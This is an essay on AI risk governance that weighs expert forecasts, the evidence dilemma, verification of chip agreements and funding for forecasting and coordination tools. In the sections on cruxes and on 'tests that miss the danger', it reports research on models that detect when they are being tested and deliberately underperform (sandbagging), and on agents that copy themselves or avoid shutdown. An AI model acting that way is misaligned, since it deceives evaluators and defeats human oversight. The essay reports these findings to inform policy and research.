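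The minister could try to choose between experts by the accuracy of their past predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts that 169 people made in 2022. The superforecasters and the specialists disagreed widely about long-term dangers. On the 38 short-term questions with answers by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, so she cannot tell from their records which group to trust.

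### Eight weeks of argument

If experts disagree mainly because they have never heard each other's best arguments, discussion should bring them together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an attempt to reduce disagreement this way in spring 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The institute recruited 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned that it might. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover.

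Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism community. For eight weeks, the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Group | Median chance of catastrophe at the start | At the end |
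|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even the five-point fall was partly due to outside events. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public began paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the result, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

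The two groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants had in mind the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Neither starting point is obviously a mistake, and it is hard to say what evidence from the next few years would refute either of them.

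The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds the most and would mostly be known by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

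That average can hide large changes of mind. The institute gives the example of a concerned person who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. If the event happened, this person's estimate would fall to about 6%, and if it did not, it would rise to about 30%. Surprising evidence can therefore change someone's estimate a great deal, even though nobody can plan on finding it.

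### New evidence and better reasoning

The collaboration suggests that new evidence is more useful than further debate for people who already think carefully. Eighty hours of work moved the median sceptic's estimate by 0.02 percentage points. Sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their views, but that theoretical arguments usually did not. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face was closer to such a demonstration than anything they had seen in 2023, though it did not show that the agents could avoid shutdown.

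The same result is much weaker evidence of what better reasoning would do for everyone else. The institute chose people who disagreed strongly and had thought hard about the future, so they had less to gain from another argument than a minister who has never considered the subject. There were also only 22 participants. The project later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

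Evidence may also spread through trust. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their peers would change their minds. The institute thinks this is probably because someone they respect changing their mind would suggest surprising new information. If so, a demonstration that convinced a few respected sceptics could matter more than its average value to each participant suggests.

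Sceptics and people concerned about AI risk may not need to agree on the probability of catastrophe to support some of the same policies. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, the expected toll is 9.6 million lives at the sceptics' final estimate of 0.12% and 1.6 billion at the concerned group's 20%. Even the lower toll would justify expensive safety tests and inspections, so the disagreement matters most for far more expensive measures, such as stopping frontier development for many years.

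*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, has a dice example that helps separate ignorance from bad reasoning. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die and exactly one has a star, you know that the chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. Perfect reasoning cannot narrow this range, but looking at another side would.

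Someone who has bet against the star might insist that all three hidden sides are blank, which is bad reasoning that better epistemics could correct. An executive who doubts AI risk because his company's value depends on doubting it makes the same mistake. But two honest people could still give very different answers if they assume different things about the hidden sides. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from this kind of ignorance rather than from chance. This is the main reason to class disagreement about the risk as mostly a gap in knowledge, and also why debate alone shouldn't be expected to close it.

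### Tests that miss the danger

Researchers cannot yet observe many hidden aspects of AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict what it does in the real world. In one study it cites, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

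Some models can also tell when they are being tested, and experiments have found models that perform worse in tests than elsewhere, which is known as sandbagging. If a model scores low on a dangerous ability, the company testing it may not know whether the model lacks the ability or failed to show it. An official who read all the published research on this would learn to distrust the score but would still have no better measure of the ability.

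The more basic obstacles are unsolved technical problems. Researchers cannot reliably train AI systems to behave as intended or explain why a system gives a particular answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, so people may struggle to check the supervision itself. Better societal epistemics could lead governments to fund more research on these problems, but cannot itself solve them.

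Better information sharing would help more directly with what only developers know. They keep to themselves much of what they know about their training data, the safety problems that came up and how their models did in internal evaluations. In the test's hypothetical world, every decision-maker would have this evidence. Outside evaluators could then spend less time rediscovering known faults and more time looking for new ones.

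### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide what to do before researchers fill these gaps. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly. The *International AI Safety Report* calls the resulting choice the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to the danger.

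For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found that a model can do much better if it uses more computing power while answering, so the amount used in training has become a poorer guide to what a model can do. A government that waited to regulate would have avoided this mistake, but would have had no rule in the meantime.

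The right choice depends on how likely the danger is and how much damage will happen before the evidence arrives. Suppose a rule costs 10 and would prevent damage of 100 if the danger is real. The government can act now or wait two years for proof, by which time half of any damage will have happened. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real. Acting now is worth 100*p* − 10. Waiting is worth 40*p*, because the government pays for the rule only if the danger is real and then prevents damage of 50.

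Acting now is therefore better if *p* is above one in six. If all the damage comes before the proof, as it might with an AI takeover, waiting has no value and the threshold falls to one in ten. Good reasoning improves this decision but doesn't supply the missing knowledge. It can also help people prepare for the evidence by agreeing on response plans, like those in Mengesha's proposed registry.

Scientific gaps and secrecy create the evidence dilemma, but the *International AI Safety Report* also lists market failures and coordination problems, which "persist even when evidence is available".

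### What can inspectors check today?

Verification involves both kinds of obstacle. Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train a model above a certain size. Each would want to know where the other's AI chips are, what those chips are being used for and whether the agreement allows it.

| Question | What current methods can show | What a state would still have to accept |
|---|---|---|
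| Where are the chips? | The time a chip takes to reply can rule out distant places | Tracking software on its chips |
| Is there a secret data centre? | Infrared images can reveal its heat | Visits to suspicious buildings |
| Are the chips training a model? | A power meter can detect many hidden training runs | Meters at private data centres |
| Do the operator's records match what the chips did? | Researchers have proposed devices that record network traffic | Recording devices that both sides trust |
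| Is the work allowed? | Nothing, until the parties write a rule | Limits on its own AI development |

The location check relies on the speed of light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a server in a known place sends a signal to a chip, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip from a server in Kuala Lumpur takes ten milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it is not in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be slow.

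Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, built such a check in 2025, before anyone required it, as software that customers could choose to install. On 30 November 2026, it announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to use the tool, which already covered more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for companies that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

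It is harder to tell what chips are doing. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, using signals such as power use and network traffic. As of April, nobody had systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. High power use alone does not prove that a data centre is training AI, because climate simulations also use a lot of power.

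By October, researchers had made progress on detecting disguised training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses a meter outside the chips to look for the regular rhythm of a training run, which repeats the same cycle of work. The meter could detect training hidden among the running of finished models. Over a long run, it detected most disguised cases within a day, though some disguises still made it less effective. This part of the verification problem is a gap in scientific knowledge that research seems to be closing fairly quickly.

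Other parts are at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device to record all traffic into and out of a group of chips, so that a verifier could later compare it with the operator's declaration. The proposal covers only how to collect evidence, not which work to forbid or how to check whether declared work follows the rules.

Some of these questions are political. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that shows how much states might have to accept. Operators would declare what their chips do, and an international body could limit how fast the chips communicate, so that they could run existing models but not train large new ones. The draft also discusses continuous government monitoring of private data centres, and says this has plenty of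 precedent in other industries.

Governments are already suspicious of much milder measures. When American politicians called for location checks, China's cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether its chips contained backdoors, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia builds location-check tech to curb smuggling of restricted AI chips*. Nvidia denied this and said it would publish the code for its location-check software so that outsiders could examine it. Publishing the code may answer the technical question, but a Chinese official could still object to a tool that helps the United States enforce its export controls.

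*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that checking many kinds of AI agreement is probably feasible, even if states need it very soon, but that it would take "substantial political will" and some participation by the countries under inspection. Some preparation has to start early, such as tracking existing chips and building data centres that both sides trust. Knowing how to check an agreement effectively cannot replace states' consent, but it may make consent easier to get, because states are more willing to sign a treaty if they can catch cheats.

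### Obstacles that would outlast the evidence

Verification helps less with a commitment problem when neither side is hiding anything, as in the earlier example of two states. B already knew how many chips A would have, so it needed a guarantee rather than more information.

Uneven costs and benefits are another obstacle that better knowledge alone would not remove. The Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, concludes that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods. It argues that better methods are not enough unless stronger incentives and accountability lead developers to use them. For AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, the science is fairly mature, and the main difficulty is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users cannot easily remove.

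A discovery can sometimes change incentives. In the chip game, knowing where the danger started turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If scientists found a comparable threshold for AI, some conflicts that now seem to come from self-interest might change in the same way. But nobody knows whether such a threshold exists, so it is too early to move these obstacles into the first class.

Chip smuggling shows that a lack of enforcement power can persist even when people understand the problem. Transformer describes the usual method: a shell company legally imports chips into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. The Financial Times found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had reached China in three months. Researchers and journalists could explain how the trade worked, but the American agency responsible for export controls had so little money and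 staff that stopping it was almost impossible.

Better methods can make a small agency more effective. Suppose it oversees 1,000 data centres, ten of which are secretly training banned models, and has a test that is right 95% of the time for both honest and dishonest operators. The test would flag about 59 data centres, including nine or ten of the guilty ones, so inspectors could visit those 59 instead of all 1,000. But they would still need the legal right to enter, and a government willing to shut down a data centre that its own companies or army may depend on.

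## Do tools for better reasoning deserve priority?

A better test does not help inspectors who have no right to enter a data centre, but they will need it once they have that right. Something can therefore be worth paying for even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Whether it deserves priority depends on how much it would add to safety compared with other uses of the same money, just as a town choosing between more smoke alarms and a second fire engine needs to know how many extra lives each would save.

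Epistemic tools, which help people find out what is true or likely, deserve priority if extra effort on them would reduce the risk from AI more than the same effort spent on something else.

### A forecasting tool or a way to check a treaty

Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20%, and a funder can pay for one of two projects that cost the same. One is a forecasting tool with a 10% chance of correcting the beliefs of the people whose decisions matter most. If it does, they act with probability *a*, and their action halves the risk. The tool therefore reduces the risk by 10% × *a* × 10 percentage points on average, or *a* × 1 point.

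The other project develops ways to verify an international agreement. It has a 5% chance of enabling an agreement that halves the risk, but leaders will use it only if they believe in the danger, and the probability that they do is *b*. This project is worth 5% × *b* × 10 points, or *b* × 0.5 points. The tool is the better choice if *a* is more than half of *b*.

| Chance that belief leads to action (*a*) | Chance that leaders believe (*b*) | Risk reduction from the tool | Risk reduction from verification |
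|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.6 points | 0.3 points |
| 20% | 80% | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |

These numbers are made up, and changing them can change the answer. If the tool had a 2% chance of correcting the decisive beliefs, it would be the better choice only if *a* were more than two and a half times *b*. People also disagree about *a*. Finnveden, who expects accurate beliefs to more than halve the risk of takeover, would put it close to 100%. The American cities that used only about a quarter of the nudges they had tested suggest a lower figure.

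The two projects can also make each other more valuable. Suppose leaders who believe in the danger fail to act only when they have no way to check on their rivals, so *a* is the chance that a way to check exists. If *a* is 50% and there is a 40% chance that leaders believe in the danger, they reach an agreement 20% of the time. Raising the chance of belief by 10 points reduces the risk by 0.5 points, and raising *a* by 5 points reduces it by 0.2 points. Doing both reduces it by 0.75 points, slightly more than the 0.7 points from adding the separate reductions.

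The bonus is small because both projects will probably fail. But the tool would be worth 1 point instead of 0.5 if verification were certain to work, and verification would be worth 0.5 points instead of 0.2 if leaders were certain to believe. An extra dollar is therefore often best spent on belief or verification, whichever is scarcer, and that depends on who is making the decision. Amodei and Altman already say that AI is moving too fast, but they lack a way to know what their rivals are doing. If Trump sincerely thinks the fears are overblown, belief is scarcer in Washington.

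### Finding the truth and making a deal

Many supporters of this work group epistemic tools with coordination tools, which help people with competing interests negotiate and monitor their agreements. The verification project above could produce a coordination tool. The distinction matters because a good argument for one kind of tool may not support the other. A fact checker cannot stop two states from racing if both already know the facts, but an AI system that monitors a treaty might.

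Negotiation tools could help with one of Fearon's causes of war, in which states cannot prove their strength without giving away their plans. Forethought suggests that AI tools could process private information in complete confidence. For example, both states could show their plans to an AI mediator that told them only which deals would be better for both than fighting, then deleted the plans. But each state would have to trust the mediator, and might be tempted to show it false plans. The mediator also couldn't stop a state from breaking the deal once it became stronger.

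Another kind of coordination tool answers one narrow question without revealing anything else. An AI inspector might search a company's records for a banned type of training and report only whether it found any. Such a tool could make it easier for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, which are reluctant to show them trade secrets.

Coordination tools can also do more harm than a fact checker can. Forethought warns that they could help a small clique hold on to power, and that a tool for making binding commitments could also make threats more credible. A state could use such a tool to commit itself to attacking unless its rival gave in.

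### How many people should work on this?

Forethought thinks perhaps 30% of the people working on existential risk should focus on speeding up useful AI applications, and that the right share could later exceed half. Its main practical argument is that anyone can build a tool without permission, while delaying a dangerous technology usually requires many people to agree. Builders can also work in parallel, while political campaigners often compete for the attention of the same few officials. The 30% also covers work such as automating alignment research and detecting dangerous viruses, so the share for reasoning and coordination tools would be smaller.

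Qureshi sounds more cautious. In her profile for 80,000 Hours, she suggests that perhaps a few hundred thoughtful and entrepreneurial people should work on AI tools for decision-making. She recommends this work less widely than work in more mature fields because nobody knows which projects will help and some could do harm. She acknowledges that Forethought's researchers are more optimistic, but the two views may differ little in practice, since if 1,000 people worked on existential risk, 30% of them would be 300 people.

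Qureshi also considers the objection that companies will build these tools anyway. If someone else would have built the forecasting tool six months later, the funder's money makes a difference only if the decisive choice falls within those six months. If that chance is one in ten, the tool's value falls from *a* to 0.1*a*, and verification is the better choice unless *a* is more than five times *b*. Qureshi therefore advises people to look for gaps in the market. A bank will pay for better forecasts of share prices, but few customers will pay for a tool that helps people reason about ethics.

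Forethought and Qureshi reply that a few months could matter a great deal when AI is advancing quickly. A monitoring system that arrives just before a dangerous model could let companies make commitments in time. This is a good argument for tools that someone is waiting to use, but a weaker one for tools whose developers would spend those months looking for users.

Better tools could also speed up dangerous AI, since a system good at forecasting may also be good at planning. Qureshi thinks these projects would have a tiny effect on overall progress compared with the billions companies already invest. But the benefit in the worked example is tiny too. If *a* is 30%, the tool reduces the risk by 0.3 percentage points, so it would have no net benefit if it also raised the risk from 20% to 20.3%. It therefore makes sense to start with tools such as fact checkers, which Qureshi considers much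 safer than tools for strategic planning or persuasion.

### When AI can build the tools

AI systems are doing more of the work of building software, which could change what is worth funding. According to Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, the main obstacle to good epistemic tools two years earlier was model quality. The lack of people building the tools has since become a bigger obstacle. As AI takes over the building, the obstacles will increasingly be computing power, getting people to use and trust the tools, and telling good answers from bad ones.

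Paying engineers to write a tool that an AI system could soon produce in an afternoon may therefore be a poor investment. Data can be a better investment, because some of it takes time to collect however good AI becomes. For example, developers who want a tool that gives wise advice may need a large collection of human judgements about good and bad decisions. A language model trained only on text from before a certain date would also be useful, because researchers could test its forecasts on later events without waiting years for the results.

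Good answers are much easier to recognise from some tools than from others. Readers can eventually check a forecast of next year's inflation against the actual figure. But they may find a tool's new way of thinking about consciousness satisfying without being able to tell whether it is right. Training such a tool to please its readers could make it persuasive rather than accurate. Forethought also worries that people might come to rely on a mediocre tool that keeps recommending itself over better ones.

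The worked example leaves out this danger. Suppose the tool has a 10% chance of correcting leaders' beliefs but also a 4% chance of wrongly reassuring leaders who would otherwise have acted. If each mistake does as much harm as a correction does good, the tool's value falls from *a* to 0.6*a*. Forethought recommends tools that outsiders can audit, and suggests that organisations without the money to build the best tools could test other people's. For a small funder, those tests may be a better investment than another tool.

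### Tools for a few important people

A tool doesn't have to reach the whole public to be useful, according to *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*. Labels that show where a video came from work best if most people trust them, but a tool that searches public records could help a few journalists expose an abuse of power. A tool that helps people question their own reasoning could matter a lot even if only a handful of leaders used it. The post adds that such tools can be built without a new law.

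This is a strong argument, because it avoids the hardest part of educating the public. But people who already have money and power are the most likely to get the best tools. Qureshi, who supports the field, points out in the 2026 critique discussed earlier that tools which turn computing power into better decisions will mainly help whoever owns the computers. AI may also help small groups collude before it helps everyone else cooperate. Qureshi therefore wants a deliberate effort to make the tools widely available. A funder who begins with a few important users would have to choose them carefully, perhaps starting with courts, legislatures and journalists rather than those who already have the most power.

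The post also argues that epistemic tools make safety work as a whole more robust. Many other plans depend on governments or AI companies, and those plans could all fail if the political climate is hostile. Suppose two plans each have a 30% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 51% if they are independent, but may be only 30% if both depend entirely on the same government's goodwill.

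But epistemic tools are unlikely to be as independent of other safety measures as this suggests. If they are valuable mainly because they make other measures work better, they offer little protection when those measures fail. For example, a tool meant to help persuade a minister to sign a treaty will fail along with the treaty if the minister refuses to listen. Epistemic tools protect more against such failures if they don't depend on the same people, for instance if they help journalists when both the government and the companies are hostile.

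### The critical path

In project management, the critical path is the chain of tasks that determines when a project finishes. Painting the fence sooner does not finish a house sooner if the builders are still waiting for the roof. The 2026 critique applies this idea to tools for reasoning and coordination. The critic thinks safety probably depends mostly on strong democratic oversight and international coordination, and that even one of the very best start-ups would do little for either. Parliaments and treaty organisations are slow to adopt new technology, partly by design.

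The critic gives the example of deliberation tools, which could use AI to help thousands of citizens discuss a policy and find out where they agree. Such tools would be useful in a healthy democracy, but they might matter little if AI had taken over most jobs and ordinary people had lost their power to strike or withhold taxes. One reader replied that better deliberation could at least slow that loss of power.

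The critic still favours the field, and thinks people concerned about AI risk put too much effort into strategies designed to help the leading AI companies. Epistemic tools should improve automatically as AI does, and even a three-month head start could be valuable. Many start-ups would probably produce a few successes and some useful experience. So the objection is mainly a reason to choose projects more carefully. In the worked example, a popular product that changes no important decision has an *a* of zero, however many people it informs. Before paying for a product, a funder could ask its makers which decision they expect it to change and who will make that decision.

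People who agree that most products are off the critical path can still disagree about what is on it. Another reader thought democratic oversight and international coordination were too difficult, and recommended focusing on the American executive branch and individual members of Congress. The critic would not give up on democracy, even at a somewhat higher risk of catastrophe. Better forecasts would not settle this disagreement, because it is partly about what kind of world is worth saving.

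### Is there enough time?

Institutions may also be too slow to use better tools before AI becomes dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI will probably kill everyone, wrote that filling Twitter with scientifically sound arguments from a language model would not stop some company from destroying the world six months later. One participant in a later discussion saw no point in trying to make humanity more competent if dangerous AI arrives less than about three years after AI becomes good enough to improve institutions.

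Experience gives this objection some support. The British government was slow to act on the lessons of Exercise Cygnus, even though doing so required no new technology. Forethought may be right that AI will soon build excellent tools very quickly, but parliaments will not learn to use them as fast.

How strong the objection is depends on when the decisive choices will be made. The tool's value in the worked example should be multiplied by the chance that people adopt it in time. Someone who expects AGI around 2050, like the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, can treat that chance as close to 100%. Someone who thinks adoption will take three years, and sees a 60% chance that the decisive choices will be made before then, should reduce the tool's value from *a* to 0.4*a*. But the objection also lowers the value of verification, perhaps by more, because a treaty needs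 inspectors, equipment and years of negotiation.

Individuals can adopt a tool much faster than institutions can. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes buying an AI forecast that took five minutes and cost $8. It gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources. A competing AI system gave 8.8%, and a human forecaster with an excellent record gave 5% to 10%. All three could be wrong, and the answer may not be known until 2040. A minister could buy such a forecast without a new budget or department, but it would be hard to persuade her to trust it more than her own advisers.

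### Who pays for the tools?

Funding for this work is growing in some places and shrinking in others. Coefficient Giving, the large philanthropic funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026. One forum user counted $15.9 million in grants from the fund in 2025. Coefficient Giving still makes its most important forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI, so the closure is only weak evidence that it has lost faith in forecasting.

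Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning had offered $8 million to $10 million in total, with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million. After Coefficient Giving announced in February that the fund would close, it expected to support fewer projects than planned. If each worker costs $200,000 a year, even the full $10 million would have paid for only 50 people for one year, far fewer than the few hundred Qureshi has in mind. By contrast, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance says it expects its giving in that area to keep growing in 2026.

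Smaller funders mostly support early experiments. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered people $25,000 to $50,000 to spend 12 weeks developing epistemic and coordination tools. The Cosmos Institute's *Project Grants, AI and Truth-Seeking* offered $1 million in cash and computing credits, mostly in grants of $1,000 to $10,000 for 90-day prototype projects. These grants can pay for testing whether an idea works, but they will not get a tool into a government department and keep it running there.

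Funding is also available for coordination. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* invites projects that automate research and forecasting, and the institute's *Coordination and accountability* invites work on how people and AI systems can cooperate and monitor each other. The institute awards about $5 million a year in total. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offers up to $10 million for research on the risks from large numbers of interacting AI agents. Solving that related problem would not give rival governments a reason to trust each other.

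Much more money may be coming. *Closing the LTFF*, a fund manager's account of why a long-running AI safety fund is closing, mentions billions of dollars in potential donations from employees of AI companies. If that money arrives, good projects may become scarcer than funding. The donors would have a stake in the industry, which is another reason to pay for independent tests of the tools they support.

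### Have forecasts changed important decisions?

The best evidence for epistemic tools would be a major decision that someone made differently because of one. Forecasting is a good place to look, since funders have supported it for years. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold estimates that donors in the effective altruism community have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. He expects that much money to have led to clearly better decisions, but he doesn't think it has led to many. He credits other charitable spending with getting hens out of cages, and can't point to anything comparable from forecasting.

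The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive replied in *Comment on "Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It"*. He says the institute's work has informed frontier developers' policies on when more capable models need stronger safeguards, and that it has advised senior American national security officials. Most of the details are confidential. The clearest effect he can describe publicly is on a funder, Coefficient Giving. He says it invited proposals for better benchmarks partly because of forecasts from a 2022 tournament. The forecasters predicted that AI would soon master most existing benchmarks, and that this would do little to settle disagreements about AI's effects.

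Other practitioners report similar influence. A member of the Swift Centre, which sells forecasting services, replied to the original post that it had worked with frontier AI companies and was advising a British minister's team on a central policy. In *Should forecasting receive more or less EA funding?*, a participant cites such cases as evidence that governments, company safety teams and large charitable funds have used forecasting. These people probably know their clients well, but they also have an interest in finding that their work matters. Their clients may also use a forecast without changing a decision because of it. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Vice President Vance read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI leads to disaster, but that doesn't show whether he did anything differently.

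Some forecasters admit that their clients often ignore them. *Why forecasting fails decision makers* claims that even effective altruist organisations, which champion forecasting, struggle to use it in their own decisions. Another practitioner said he knew of more than 150 organisations whose forecasts had not changed their decisions. Acting on the forecasts would have required someone to admit a mistake or give up some control. If this is typical, more accurate forecasts will achieve little until the people who receive them have a reason to act.

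A forecast can also influence a decision for the worse. One critic of the institute objected that the superforecasters in its 2022 tournament gave extinction from AI too low a probability. Their median estimate was 0.38% by 2100, and he considered even 1% absurdly low. If he is right, a company that relied on their forecasts might take too few precautions. The institute's chief executive answered that most of its work with AI companies concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists have largely agreed. But he admits that both groups have often underestimated how fast AI improves.

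A fairer test would follow the example of the Brazilian mayors. Researchers could ask officials or company managers to write down what they plan to do, give a random half of them a forecast, and check months later what they all did. If the forecasts were about events within the next year, the researchers could also find out whether those who changed their plans were right to. Even a few dozen decisions would give funders a better estimate of *a* than the confidential successes they now can't check.
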